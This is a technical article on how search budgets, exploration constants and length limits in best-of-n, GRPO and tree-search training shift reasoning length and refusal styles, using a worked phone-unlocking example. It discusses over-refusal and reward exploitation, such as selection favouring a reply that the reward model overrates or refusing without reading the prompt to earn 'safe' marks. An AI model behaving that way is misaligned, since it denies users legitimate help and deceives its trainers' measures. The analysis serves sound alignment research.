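# How Search Budgets and Depth Limits in Training Shape Reasoning Length and Refusals

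## How search makes training data, and which settings it needs

Large language models are trained in stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from a large amount of text. In later stages, developers shape how the model answers, including how it works through a mathematics problem or refuses a dangerous request. Much of the data for these later stages can come from the model itself. The model attempts the same prompt several times, a reward function scores the attempts, and training moves the model towards the ones that scored well. Producing and comparing attempts is a form of search. Developers must choose its settings, such as how many attempts to make, how long each may run, and how far to stray from what the model would ordinarily write.

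Developers design the reward to favor the answers they want, but it can rank only the answers that the search has produced. If a certain kind of answer never turns up during training, or hits the length limit before it is complete, the high score it would have received has no effect. Two developers could therefore start with the same model and reward, choose different search settings, and end with models that reason at different lengths or refuse in different ways. The evidence on how often this happens and how much it matters is uneven, because researchers have varied search settings mostly in games and mathematics and much less in safety training.

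### The training loop

The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over possible next steps or answers. The prior is that distribution before a search has changed it. In each round of training, the policy generates candidates and the reward scores them. A selection rule then turns the scores into a training target, which may be a distribution, a single answer, or a pair of answers with one marked as better. An update moves the policy towards that target. The next round starts from the updated policy, so what the search finds early affects what it can find later.

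Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber named this loop Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The expert is a slow but strong tree search, and the apprentice is a neural network that imitates the expert's choices and then guides the next search. They compared this to a person who builds intuition by studying worked problems and later uses it to direct careful analysis.

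*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) divides any training method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that sets the size of each update. Most search settings belong to the data source, as does the choice between sampling candidates from a frozen earlier copy of the model and sampling them from the current policy. A developer can change any of these data-source settings without changing the reward function.

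### Independent attempts: best-of-n and GRPO

A rollout is one complete attempt at a prompt, from the current point to a final answer. The simplest search, best-of-n selection, draws n rollouts and trains the model on the one with the highest reward. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead keeps every rollout whose final answer is correct. Both methods leave the discarded rollouts out of the training data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use them, because it raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. The best rollout becomes the preferred text and a poor one the rejected text.

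Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, uses every rollout. It draws a group of G rollouts for one prompt, then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO, an older method, needs a second large model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

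An answer therefore counts as good or bad only in comparison with the others in its group. When every rollout earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update no direction. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens when prompts are too easy or too hard, or when the policy has become repetitive. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) starts from the same weakness and treats the quality of the update as dependent on the group's diversity.

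### Tree search

Best-of-n and GRPO run each attempt separately from start to finish. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of partial solutions and spends more effort on the branches that score well. The tree starts with the current position, called the root, and the search makes a fixed number of passes from there, the simulation count (N). Each pass has four steps:

1. Selection. The search walks down the existing tree, choosing at each point between options that have done well and options it has tried little. A formula strikes the balance, and the exploration constant (c) sets how much weight the untried options receive.
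2. Expansion. On reaching the edge of the tree, the search adds a new position.
3. Rollout. From the new position the search plays on to the end, in the earliest programs by random moves, and notes the result.
4. Backpropagation. The result travels back up the path to the root, and every position along the way updates its count of visits and its score.

An example in the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) shows how visit counts build up. Two moves, A and B, are available at the root. The first pass adds A and ends in a win; the second adds B and ends in a loss. On the third pass, the selection formula gives A a score of 1.83 and B a score of 0.83, so the search goes through A, adds a move beneath it and wins again. The formula also gives each move a bonus that grows while the move goes unvisited, so B's score is now closer to A's, but the fourth pass still goes through A. After four passes,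 A has three visits and B has one.

A program that only has to play would now choose A. It would normally go by the number of visits rather than the win rate, since a high win rate may rest on very few passes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a game-playing program that also uses the visit counts to train its neural network. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, which serves as the prior, and an estimate of the final result, which replaces the rollout. After 800 simulations, the search converts its visit counts into shares, which become the training target for the move probabilities. In the example above, the target would be 75% for A and 25% for B. The training target for the estimated result is the actual outcome of the game. Starting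 from random play, AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess, then beat Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, in a 100-game match without losing a game.

The training target for the moves therefore records how the search distributed its simulations. Changing the number of simulations or the exploration constant can change this target, even when the rules of the game and the reward for winning stay the same.

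*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method changes when it is applied to language. There is no opponent, the language model samples the possible next steps, and a reward suited to the task replaces winning and losing. A later survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes some systems whose trees branch at each stage of the reasoning and others in which every node is a complete draft and every branch is a revision. The good paths become training data, and the survey lists alignment and safety among the fields that now use such data. One example is STAIR, a safety-training system built on tree search.

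The same survey warns that more searching can make results worse where the reward only loosely tracks quality, because the search can find and exploit the reward's mistakes. Tree search helps most where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code. No simple checker exists for a good refusal, so safety training has to rely on less dependable rewards.

### The settings

The search budget is the total amount of search done for one prompt, measured in rollouts, simulations or tokens. Several settings determine its size and how it is allocated.

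| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation count (N) | Passes a tree search makes from one starting position | 800 in AlphaZero (Silver and colleagues) |
| Children per node | Alternatives the tree holds at each point | Every legal move in chess; a handful of sampled continuations in text |
| Exploration constant (c) | How strongly the search favours options it has tried little | 1 to 4 for mathematics (Wei and colleagues) |
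| Sampling temperature | How often the model picks less likely tokens | 0.6 to 0.8 for writing code (Wei and colleagues) |
| Depth limit | Steps the tree may look ahead | 8 to 20 for mathematics (Wei and colleagues) |
| Length limit | Tokens a rollout may contain before the system cuts it off | 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath* |
| Group size (G) | Rollouts that GRPO draws for each prompt | 64 in *DeepSeekMath* |

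The number of children matters more in text than in chess, because the rules of chess determine every legal move, but nobody can list every possible next sentence. A language-model search usually considers only the few continuations that the model happens to sample. If a type of reply is missing from that sample, the search can't explore it, whatever the exploration constant. A low sampling temperature keeps the model close to its most probable wording, so raising the temperature makes rarer replies more likely to appear. AlphaZero does something similar for games by adding random noise to the prior at the root, so that unlikely moves get tried.

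Some systems also apply a temperature to the visit counts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules for itself. In Atari games, the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25 during training, so the program chose the most visited action more often.

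A depth limit counts steps in the tree and a length limit counts tokens, so a ten-step search can still produce a very long text if each step is a paragraph. Reaching a length limit also affects the score. AlphaZero's training stopped chess and shogi games that went on too long and recorded them as draws, worth 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. In language-model training, truncation (cutting off a rollout at the length limit) usually happens before the model has given an answer, so the rollout earns no reward for a correct final answer. Long attempts therefore score worse than they would without the limit, even though the reward function is the same.

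The best value for one setting can also depend on another. *Learning to Play* reports experiments in which tree search simplified a large algebraic expression. The best exploration constant was about 0.4 with 300 expansions of the tree, and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000. An experiment that raises only the simulation count may therefore compare a well-tuned search with a badly tuned one. The amount of search also differs between fields. The textbook gives 1,000 to 10,000 passes as typical for MCTS, while Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 rollouts for mathematics with language models.

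### Search in training and search in use

AlphaZero searches during both training and play, but on very different budgets. Its 800 simulations per move in training took about 40 milliseconds in chess, while it had a minute per move in matches against other programs. The 2025 survey by Wei and colleagues distinguishes training, which permanently changes the model's weights, from search at the time of use, which works on one problem and leaves the weights unchanged.

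An experiment on what search teaches a network has to separate the effect of search during training from the effect of search during testing. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks at different simulation counts and then tested all of them at 50 simulations per move, so any difference in play had to come from the training.

Language models often do no search when they answer. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained MuZero-like programs on board games, ran 50 simulations at each selected position, and turned the records into written reasoning about the chosen move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply. They then trained language models on these texts. The average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, without any search at answer time.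 Chatbot users also often receive a single rollout from the trained policy, so anything the training search contributed must already be in that policy's probabilities.

### Reasoning length, refusal style and over-refusal

Reasoning length is the number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. It is a poor guide to the answer, because a model can reason for a thousand tokens and then refuse in one line. A study of refusals has to measure reasoning length and the final answer separately.

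In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguished four refusal styles, or forms a refusal can take. A direct refusal only declines. An explained refusal adds the reason, and a redirection declines but offers related information. Partial compliance gives general information without usable detail and without announcing a refusal. In their study of 480 participants, partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with direct refusal. In the experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when an explanation came with them, while the frequency of refusals made no significant difference overall.

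Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used a more detailed scheme. They first recorded whether a reply delivered all, part or none of what the user had asked for. For replies that delivered none, they noted the stated reason, if any (inability, the developer's policy, or ethics), and then the wording, including apologies, moral criticism and any alternative help. They distinguished between offering an alternative and supplying one. Across 16 models and 200 harmful prompts, the models complied fully or partly 21% of the time, and most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they define "partial compliance" differently. In this scheme, the reply must deliver a recognisable part of the requested output.

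Over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, is hard to avoid because the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. One of the test questions that Zheng and colleagues used asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. They paired it with two motives, and the model receives the same words whether the user is a humorist collecting material for a coffee-table book or a person looking for jokes to turn against some group.

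### An example with two replies

Suppose a user asks how to get into a phone without the passcode. The user may have inherited the phone or stolen it. Suppose also that the model replies in only two ways. In 90% of attempts it gives a bare refusal, which earns a reward of 0.6. In the other 10% it reasons about the request, declines to explain how to defeat the lock, and describes how an owner or heir can ask the manufacturer for help. This much longer reply earns 0.8.

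These numbers are invented, and the ranking they assume may not hold in practice. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they scored partial compliance, a similar style, too low. The example assumes that the more helpful reply already gets the higher reward, so that any obstacle to that reply must come from the search.

With a single rollout, the developers will most likely see a bare refusal and have nothing to compare it with. In a GRPO group of eight with seven bare refusals and one reasoned reply, the average reward is 0.625. The reasoned reply gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each refusal about −0.4, so training shifts probability towards the reasoned reply. If all eight rollouts are bare refusals, every advantage is zero, and the 0.8 reward for a reasoned reply does not affect the update.

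## How simulation count and exploration constant shape what a tree search teaches

AlphaZero's network learns to copy the visit counts of its own search, so the rule that hands out visits also determines what the network learns. At each position in the tree, the search takes the option with the highest selection score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

In this rule, called PUCT, a is one option, Q(a) is the average value the search has found for it so far, and P(a) is its prior. n(a) is the number of visits to that option, and N is the total number of visits at this position. At the root, N ends up equal to the simulation count. The exploration constant c scales the second term, a bonus that is proportional to the option's prior, shrinks each time the search visits the option, and grows slowly while the search visits other options.

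The rule began as a heuristic, and nobody had derived it from a stated goal. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out afterwards what it aims at. They showed that the shares of visits approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y), where λ = c · √N / (|A| + N)

The first part is the average value of an option drawn from y, and the second is a penalty for moving y away from the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(a) · log(P(a) / y(a)) over all options, which is zero when y equals the prior and grows as they differ more. The penalty weight λ depends on the exploration constant c, the simulation count N and the number of options |A|. Once N is much larger than |A|, λ is close to c/√N, so quadrupling the simulation count weakens the penalty about as much as halving c. The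 target is therefore close to the prior after a short search and mostly follows the values after a long one.

The maximisation has a closed-form solution:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

The number u is larger than every Q(a) and is chosen so that the shares add up to 1. In *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, Frankston and Howard (2026) explain that every option has the same selection score at the solution, and that u is essentially that score. The search drifts towards this state because it always visits the option with the highest score, and each visit lowers that option's bonus.

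Grill and colleagues also prove that no option's share of the visits differs from the exact solution by more than (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With two options, that limit is 10 percentage points at N = 8 and half a point at N = 200. With the 362 moves of a full-size Go board, it is still 31 points at N = 800, so the guarantee is weak when there are many options. The proof counts one extra visit for every option and assumes that the target is fixed, but in a real search the values and λ change with every pass.

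### The two replies, worked through

We can apply the formula to the phone request from the previous section. The bare refusal has a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.6, and the reasoned reply has a prior of 0.1 and a value of 0.8. Suppose these are the only two options at the root and both values are known from the start.

Write u as 0.8 + x. The reasoned reply's share is then 0.1λ / x, and the refusal's is 0.9λ / (x + 0.2). Setting their sum to 1 and clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation:

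x² + (0.2 − λ)x − 0.02λ = 0

For c = 1.5 and N = 200, λ is 1.5 × 14.14 / 202, or 0.105. The positive root is x = 0.0185, and the reasoned reply's share is 0.0105 / 0.0185, about 57%. The same steps give the other rows.

| Simulation count (N) | Exploration constant (c) | Penalty weight (λ) | x | Reasoned reply's share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.424 | 0.257 | 16% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 0.0185 | 57% |
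| 800 | 1.5 | 0.053 | 0.0069 | 77% |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.0041 | 85% |
| 200 | 3 | 0.210 | 0.0700 | 30% |

The rewards are the same in every row. With 8 simulations the network learns to keep giving a bare refusal in five cases out of six, and with 800 it learns to give the reasoned reply in three out of four. The prior's influence fades slowly because the worse option's share falls in proportion to 1/√N. Frankston and Howard describe the same rate in a game with two slot machines, where the search never stops sampling the worse machine. Raising the reasoned reply's share to 95% would take about 18,000 simulations.

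The effect of the exploration constant c depends on its size relative to the gap between the values, because multiplying c and all the values by the same number leaves the target unchanged. The version of AlphaZero that Grill and colleagues describe rescales values during the search, so that the lowest in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If 0.6 and 0.8 were those extremes, the gap would grow from 0.2 to 1, and at c = 1.5 and N = 200 the reasoned reply's share would rise from 57% to 91%.

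Small changes can accumulate over repeated rounds of training. If the network copied each target perfectly, searches of only 8 simulations would raise the probability of the reasoned reply from 10% to 16%, 25%, 36%, 48%, 59%, 69% and 78% over seven rounds. A small simulation count would then delay the change without preventing it. This conclusion assumes that the search has the value of the reasoned reply, which it can obtain only by trying that reply.

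### Options the search never tries

The same example can also be worked with values that the search has to find. In the algorithm that Frankston and Howard set out, every option starts with a value of zero. If the first pass goes to the refusal because it has the higher prior, then before the second pass the refusal scores 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 1.275 and the reasoned reply scores 0 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 1/1 = 0.15, so the search chooses the refusal again. The reasoned reply's bonus keeps growing, but the search doesn't choose that reply until the 32nd pass.

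A search with N = 8 therefore ends with eight visits to the refusal and none to the reasoned reply, although the closed-form solution gives the reasoned reply 16%. Training on those visit counts pushes the reasoned reply's probability below its initial 10%, even though it has the higher reward. The next search then starts from a lower prior and needs still more passes to reach it. Adding random noise at the root, as AlphaZero does, can break this cycle.

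The exact solution can't produce a zero of this kind, because the penalty becomes infinite when an option with a positive prior gets no share. Visit counts are whole numbers, so with eight visits a share can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Grill and colleagues also point out that when the search finds a good option late, it needs many more passes before the counts reflect it.

Lowering c now has two opposing effects. It reduces the prior's influence once the values are known, but it also shrinks the bonus that leads the search to an untried option. The results at N = 200 are as follows.

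| Exploration constant (c) | Share by the formula, values known | First visit to the reasoned reply | Share of actual visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | pass 163 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 57% | pass 32 | 57% |
| 3 | 30% | pass 18 | 30% |

With c at 1.5 or 3, the search finds the reasoned reply early enough for the visit counts to reach the shares the formula predicts. With c at 0.5, only 38 passes remain when the search finds it. Lowering c from 1.5 to 0.5 therefore cuts the reasoned reply's actual share by two thirds, even though the formula predicts a larger share.

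This reversal depends on the value an untried option starts with. Grill and colleagues start it at the lowest value found anywhere in the tree, which in the example would be 0.6, the same as the refusal's value. The constant c then cancels out of the comparison. Without rescaling, the reasoned reply gets its first visit on the ninth or tenth pass whatever c is, so a search with N = 8 still misses it.

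*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows with an example that searching only the most probable options can do worse than not searching at all. Three options have values 0, 0 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A program that examines only the two most probable options and takes the better one earns 0.

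Their remedy, Gumbel AlphaZero, randomly draws a set of options at the root without repeats, guided by the prior, so an unlikely option sometimes gets in. It then builds the target from the values instead of the visits. It gives any option the search never tried the network's estimate of the position's overall value, which counts neither for nor against that option. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which uses this method, explains that it drops visit counts because the search explores only a few of the root's options. Danihelka and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as the old one if the values are correct.

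Grill and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, training on the closed-form solution itself. This removes the rounding, but the formula still contains λ, so the simulation count and the exploration constant still shape the target. In games, both remedies help most when simulations are few.

### A rule with no prior

Tree searches before AlphaZero mostly used a rule called UCB1, and some language-model systems still use a version of it. Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, sets the two rules side by side. In the same notation, UCB1 is

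score(a) = Q(a) + c · √(log N / (1 + n(a)))

P(a) has disappeared. Two options with equal values and equal visits get the same score, however unlikely the policy considers one of them. As c grows, PUCT's visits approach the prior, while UCB1's approach an even spread over the options in the tree. For the two replies at N = 200, with both values known, the reasoned reply's share is:

| Exploration constant (c) | PUCT | UCB1 |
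|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 57% | 75% |
| 3 | 30% | 64% |
| Very large | 10% | 50% |

More exploration therefore has different effects under the two rules, and the difference is largest for a rare reply that is also worse. If the values were swapped, with 0.6 for the reasoned reply and 0.8 for the refusal, PUCT at c = 3 would give the reasoned reply 5% of the visits and UCB1 would give it 36%. A developer who trained on UCB1's visit counts would teach the model to produce the rare, worse reply far more often than before.

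One intermediate rule, analysed by Grill and colleagues, puts the prior inside the square root of UCB1, and at c = 1.5 it gives the reasoned reply 46%. Weichart's own rules also multiply part of the bonus by the spread of an option's results, so a reply with erratic scores gets more visits than one with steady scores. The same value of c can therefore produce quite different targets, and two systems' constants are comparable only if the systems use the same rule and reward scale.

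### Training on pairs of values

Many language-model systems search with one of these rules but then ignore the visit shares. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, sample several candidate next reasoning steps from a model and estimate the value of each by tree search. At each depth they pair the highest-value candidate with the lowest-value one and use DPO to train the model to prefer the first. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) also labels the step with the larger value as the preferred one. *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS* (2024) draws its pairs from trees built with a prior-free rule. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the safety-training paper *STAIR*, also pair steps by value, but keep only pairs in which the value gap and the preferred step's value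 both pass thresholds.

A label of this kind does not depend on the size of a visit share. In the phone example, the reasoned reply beats the refusal by 0.8 to 0.6 whether it received 16% or 77% of the visits, as long as the search tried both. The simulation count and the exploration constant still matter because they determine which nodes the search reaches and how accurately it measures them.

Inaccurate values are surprisingly harmful here because choosing the highest and lowest favours chance errors. Suppose four candidate steps are equally good, and each leads to a correct answer half the time. After four independent attempts from each, the best-looking step will on average appear 0.5 better than the worst-looking one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on that pair teaches the model to prefer a lucky step over an unlucky one. After 100 attempts from each, the average gap falls to about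 0.1.

Requiring a minimum gap helps only if the values are already fairly accurate. A threshold of 0.4 would let through about 70% of these meaningless comparisons with four attempts per step, but practically none with 100. The search also makes the problem worse for the losing step, because an early unlucky result lowers its value, so the search returns to it less often and the poor estimate stays uncorrected.

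*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for noisy values, though for updates to a whole distribution and not for pairs. The correction multiplies each option's estimated advantage by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² measures how much true advantages usually vary and σ² measures the error in this estimate. When the two are equal, the estimated advantage is halved. Since the error of an average falls as the search adds visits, a correction like this would discount a high value based on three attempts much more than one based on three hundred.

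Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are noisy and use visit counts to soften them. They treat each label as wrong with probability α, where

α = 1 / (n(winner) / n(loser) + 1)

This equals the loser's share of the pair's visits. The training loss is then lowest when the model prefers the winner with a probability equal to the winner's share, measured relative to the model before the update, so visit shares again determine the training target.

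In the phone example, PUCT at c = 3 gives the reasoned reply 60 of 200 visits, so the target preference for it would be 30%. Because this is below 50%, training would push the model towards the bare refusal, even though the reasoned reply has the higher value. At c = 1.5 the target would be about 57%, a slight push towards the reasoned reply. The constant could therefore change the direction of training, which a reader would not guess from a description of the method as "preferring the higher-valued step". Xie and colleagues also take their pairs from parent nodes with many visits spread unevenly over the children, so the search settings influence which comparisons enter the data.

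### From a list of moves to free text

Grill and colleagues proved their result for a fixed list of options and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Applying it to a model's replies is an inference, and several of its assumptions change in that setting.

Most basically, a language-model search works with a fixed list of only a few sampled continuations. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) developed the theory for this situation in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, which describes Sampled MuZero, a version of MuZero for problems with too many options to list. If the policy supplies the samples, the sampling has already applied the policy's probabilities, so the search should use each option's frequency in the sample as its prior. When few options repeat, their priors are nearly equal.

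Using the policy's own probabilities again would count the prior twice. In a sample of nine refusals and one reasoned reply, the refusals would outweigh the reasoned reply by 81 to 1 instead of the correct 9 to 1. Even with the right prior, the search over samples approaches the full search only as the sample grows. With four samples, the reasoned reply is missing 66% of the time.

It is also less clear in text what counts as one option. Ten samples might contain one reasoned reply and nine refusals, each worded differently. If every sample has a prior of one tenth, this barely changes PUCT's result. The nine refusals together still hold 90% of the prior, and at c = 1.5 and N = 200 the formula gives the reasoned reply 58% of the visits, almost the same as before. UCB1 with a very large c spreads its visits over all ten texts, so the reasoned reply gets 10% instead of the 50% in the table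 above. Merging replies with the same meaning would restore the 50%. In free text, then, UCB1 still depends on the prior, because the prior determines how many of the sampled texts are refusals.

Length also affects the search through the prior. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts are almost always less probable. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a step of 10 tokens has a probability of 35%, and a step of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. *Scattered Forest Search* (2024), a study of search for writing code, built its prior from cumulative token probabilities and found that PUCT's performance depended heavily on the quality of that prior.

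Xie and colleagues go further and divide a step's probability by a power of its length to prevent overly long reasoning. Under such a prior, a long step gets a smaller bonus than a short one of equal value, and raising c increases the difference. The exploration constant therefore directly influences reasoning length, even when the reward is unchanged. Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them would largely remove this influence.

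In many of these trees, the target applies to the next step rather than the whole reply, so small differences at each step can add up to large differences in length. If the target gives "continue reasoning" a 90% probability at each of five steps, 59% of replies will get through all five. The worked example also held the two values fixed, but the value of a reasoning step depends on what the search finds beneath it. A search that stops early may give a promising line of reasoning a low value because it has not reached the helpful reply at the end.

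## How the number of attempts and the length limit select among safe behaviours

Independent rollouts are easier to analyse than a tree, because no rollout affects where the next one goes. If a behaviour has probability p in one rollout, that rollout misses it with probability 1 − p, and n rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the behaviour appears at least once is therefore

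1 − (1 − p)^n

| Probability in one rollout (p) | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of rollouts, it takes about 3/p rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 29 rollouts when p is 10%, 299 when it is 1% and roughly 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

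### Best-of-n and refusal style

In the phone example, the reasoned reply gets a reward of 0.8 and the bare refusal 0.6, so best-of-n selects a reasoned reply whenever the n attempts include one. The top row of the table is therefore also the reasoned reply's share of the training data, which rises from 10% at n = 1 to 34% at n = 4, 57% at n = 8 and 81% at n = 16. Only the order of the rewards matters here, so the data would be the same if the reasoned reply's reward were 0.61.

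Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the formula for any number of possible replies, provided that no two have the same reward. Reply y is selected with probability

F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

where F(y) is the chance that a random reply scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. Suppose a model gives a bare refusal 90% of the time, an explained refusal 9% of the time and a refusal with safe help 1% of the time, and the reward ranks them in that order, with the last one highest. The training data then look like this:

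| Rollouts per prompt (n) | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Refusal with safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 8 | 43% | 49% | 8% |
| 32 | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% |

Three developers with the same model and reward could therefore train mainly on three different refusal styles. As n increases, the middle-ranked style becomes more common at first and then less common, because the better style turns up more often when there are more attempts.

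The effect of selection compounds over repeated rounds. If the model copies its training data exactly, the miss probability is (1 − p)^n after one round and (1 − p)^(n²) after two. Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore have the same effect as one round of best-of-16, but use eight rollouts per prompt instead of sixteen. The exact-copying assumption is doubtful for very rare behaviours. At p = 0.1% and n = 4, 1,000 prompts yield about four examples of the behaviour, and a model may learn little from so few.

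### How far best-of-n moves the policy, and where the movement goes

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sets the penalty in tree search, can also measure how far best-of-n moves the policy. Here it runs in the opposite direction, as the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's replies. The usual figure is

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. It follows from ranking all possible replies by reward and writing u for a reply's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random reply has a uniform u. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n).

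Many papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and that it is close to the true divergence only when every reply is improbable. With two equally likely replies, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Both situations occur together in free text. Any particular wording is very improbable, so the formula roughly holds for texts, but there are few refusal styles, so the shift between styles has a ceiling. In the phone example, that ceiling is log 10, or 2.3. At n = 16, the formula gives 1.8 for texts, and the shift from bare refusals to reasoned replies accounts for 1.4 of it. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9, of which the shift between styles can account for at most 2.3. The remainder, at least 3.6, must come from choosing among wordings of the same style,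 where differences in reward are likely to be small and unreliable.

This is one reason why best-of-n exploits errors in the reward more as n grows. A more direct reason is that the discovery formula also applies to errors. Suppose one reply in 1,000 explains how to defeat the lock in a way that the reward model scores at 0.9, although its true reward is 0. This 0.1% comes out of the probability of the reasoned replies. Best-of-n picks the harmful reply 0.1% of the time at n = 1, 3% at n = 32 and 63% at n = 1,000. The true average reward rises from 0.62 at n = 1 to 0.77 at n = 32, as reasoned replies displace bare refusals, and then falls to 0.29 at n = 1,000.

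Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. For best-of-n, the large model's score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the smaller model. They chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

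They also examined the simplest explanation, in which the reward equals the true value plus independent random noise. If the true value and the noise have equal variance, half of any apparent gain from selection is real. With normally distributed noise, the true value would rise more and more slowly but never fall, so the decline they observed must come from some other kind of error, such as the rare overrated reply described above.

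More accurate rewards allow a larger n in best-of-n sampling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested n up to 8,192 in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed divergence. Increasing K much beyond log M adds little and risks over-optimisation. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Safety developers usually have fewer comparisons for a narrow kind of request than overall, so an n that works well on average may be too large for those requests.

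### What GRPO does with a rare success

GRPO trains on all the rollouts in a group, so a different calculation applies. Suppose the reward takes two values, 1 and 0, and k of the G rollouts earn the higher one. The group average is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives these advantages:

success: √((G − k)/k)  failure: −√(k/(G − k))

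A lone success therefore has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 2.6 at G = 8, as in the phone example, 3.9 at G = 16 and 7.9 at G = 64. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because standardisation removes both the average reward and the size of the gap. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) likewise derives that only the sign of the reward difference matters for large groups with two possible answers.

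This matters for refusals because reward models usually give graded scores. Eight bare refusals in slightly different words might score between 0.598 and 0.602. Standardisation then turns these meaningless differences into advantages of ordinary size. A group without any reasoned reply can therefore still produce an update, but the update mostly reflects noise.

The large advantage for a rare success can also reward luck, as *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes for multiple-choice questions. With four options and G = 16, guessing alone should produce about four correct answers. If only one rollout is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.9, whether it came from reasoning or luck. A safety grader that only records "safe" or "unsafe" creates a similar problem, since a model can earn a "safe" mark on every harmful prompt by refusing without reading it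 closely.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that GRPO gives rare successes too little weight. The two papers use different reference points. For a behaviour with p = 1%, the advantage of a success calculated from the true average and standard deviation would be √99, or 9.9. A lone success at G = 8 gets 2.6, well below that figure but well above the 1.0 that each success gets in an evenly split group. The shortfall arises because a group of eight with any successes has a success rate of at least 12.5%, so the success rate in any group that provides a learning signal overstates how common the behaviour is.

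Most groups can't teach anything when p is small. A group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

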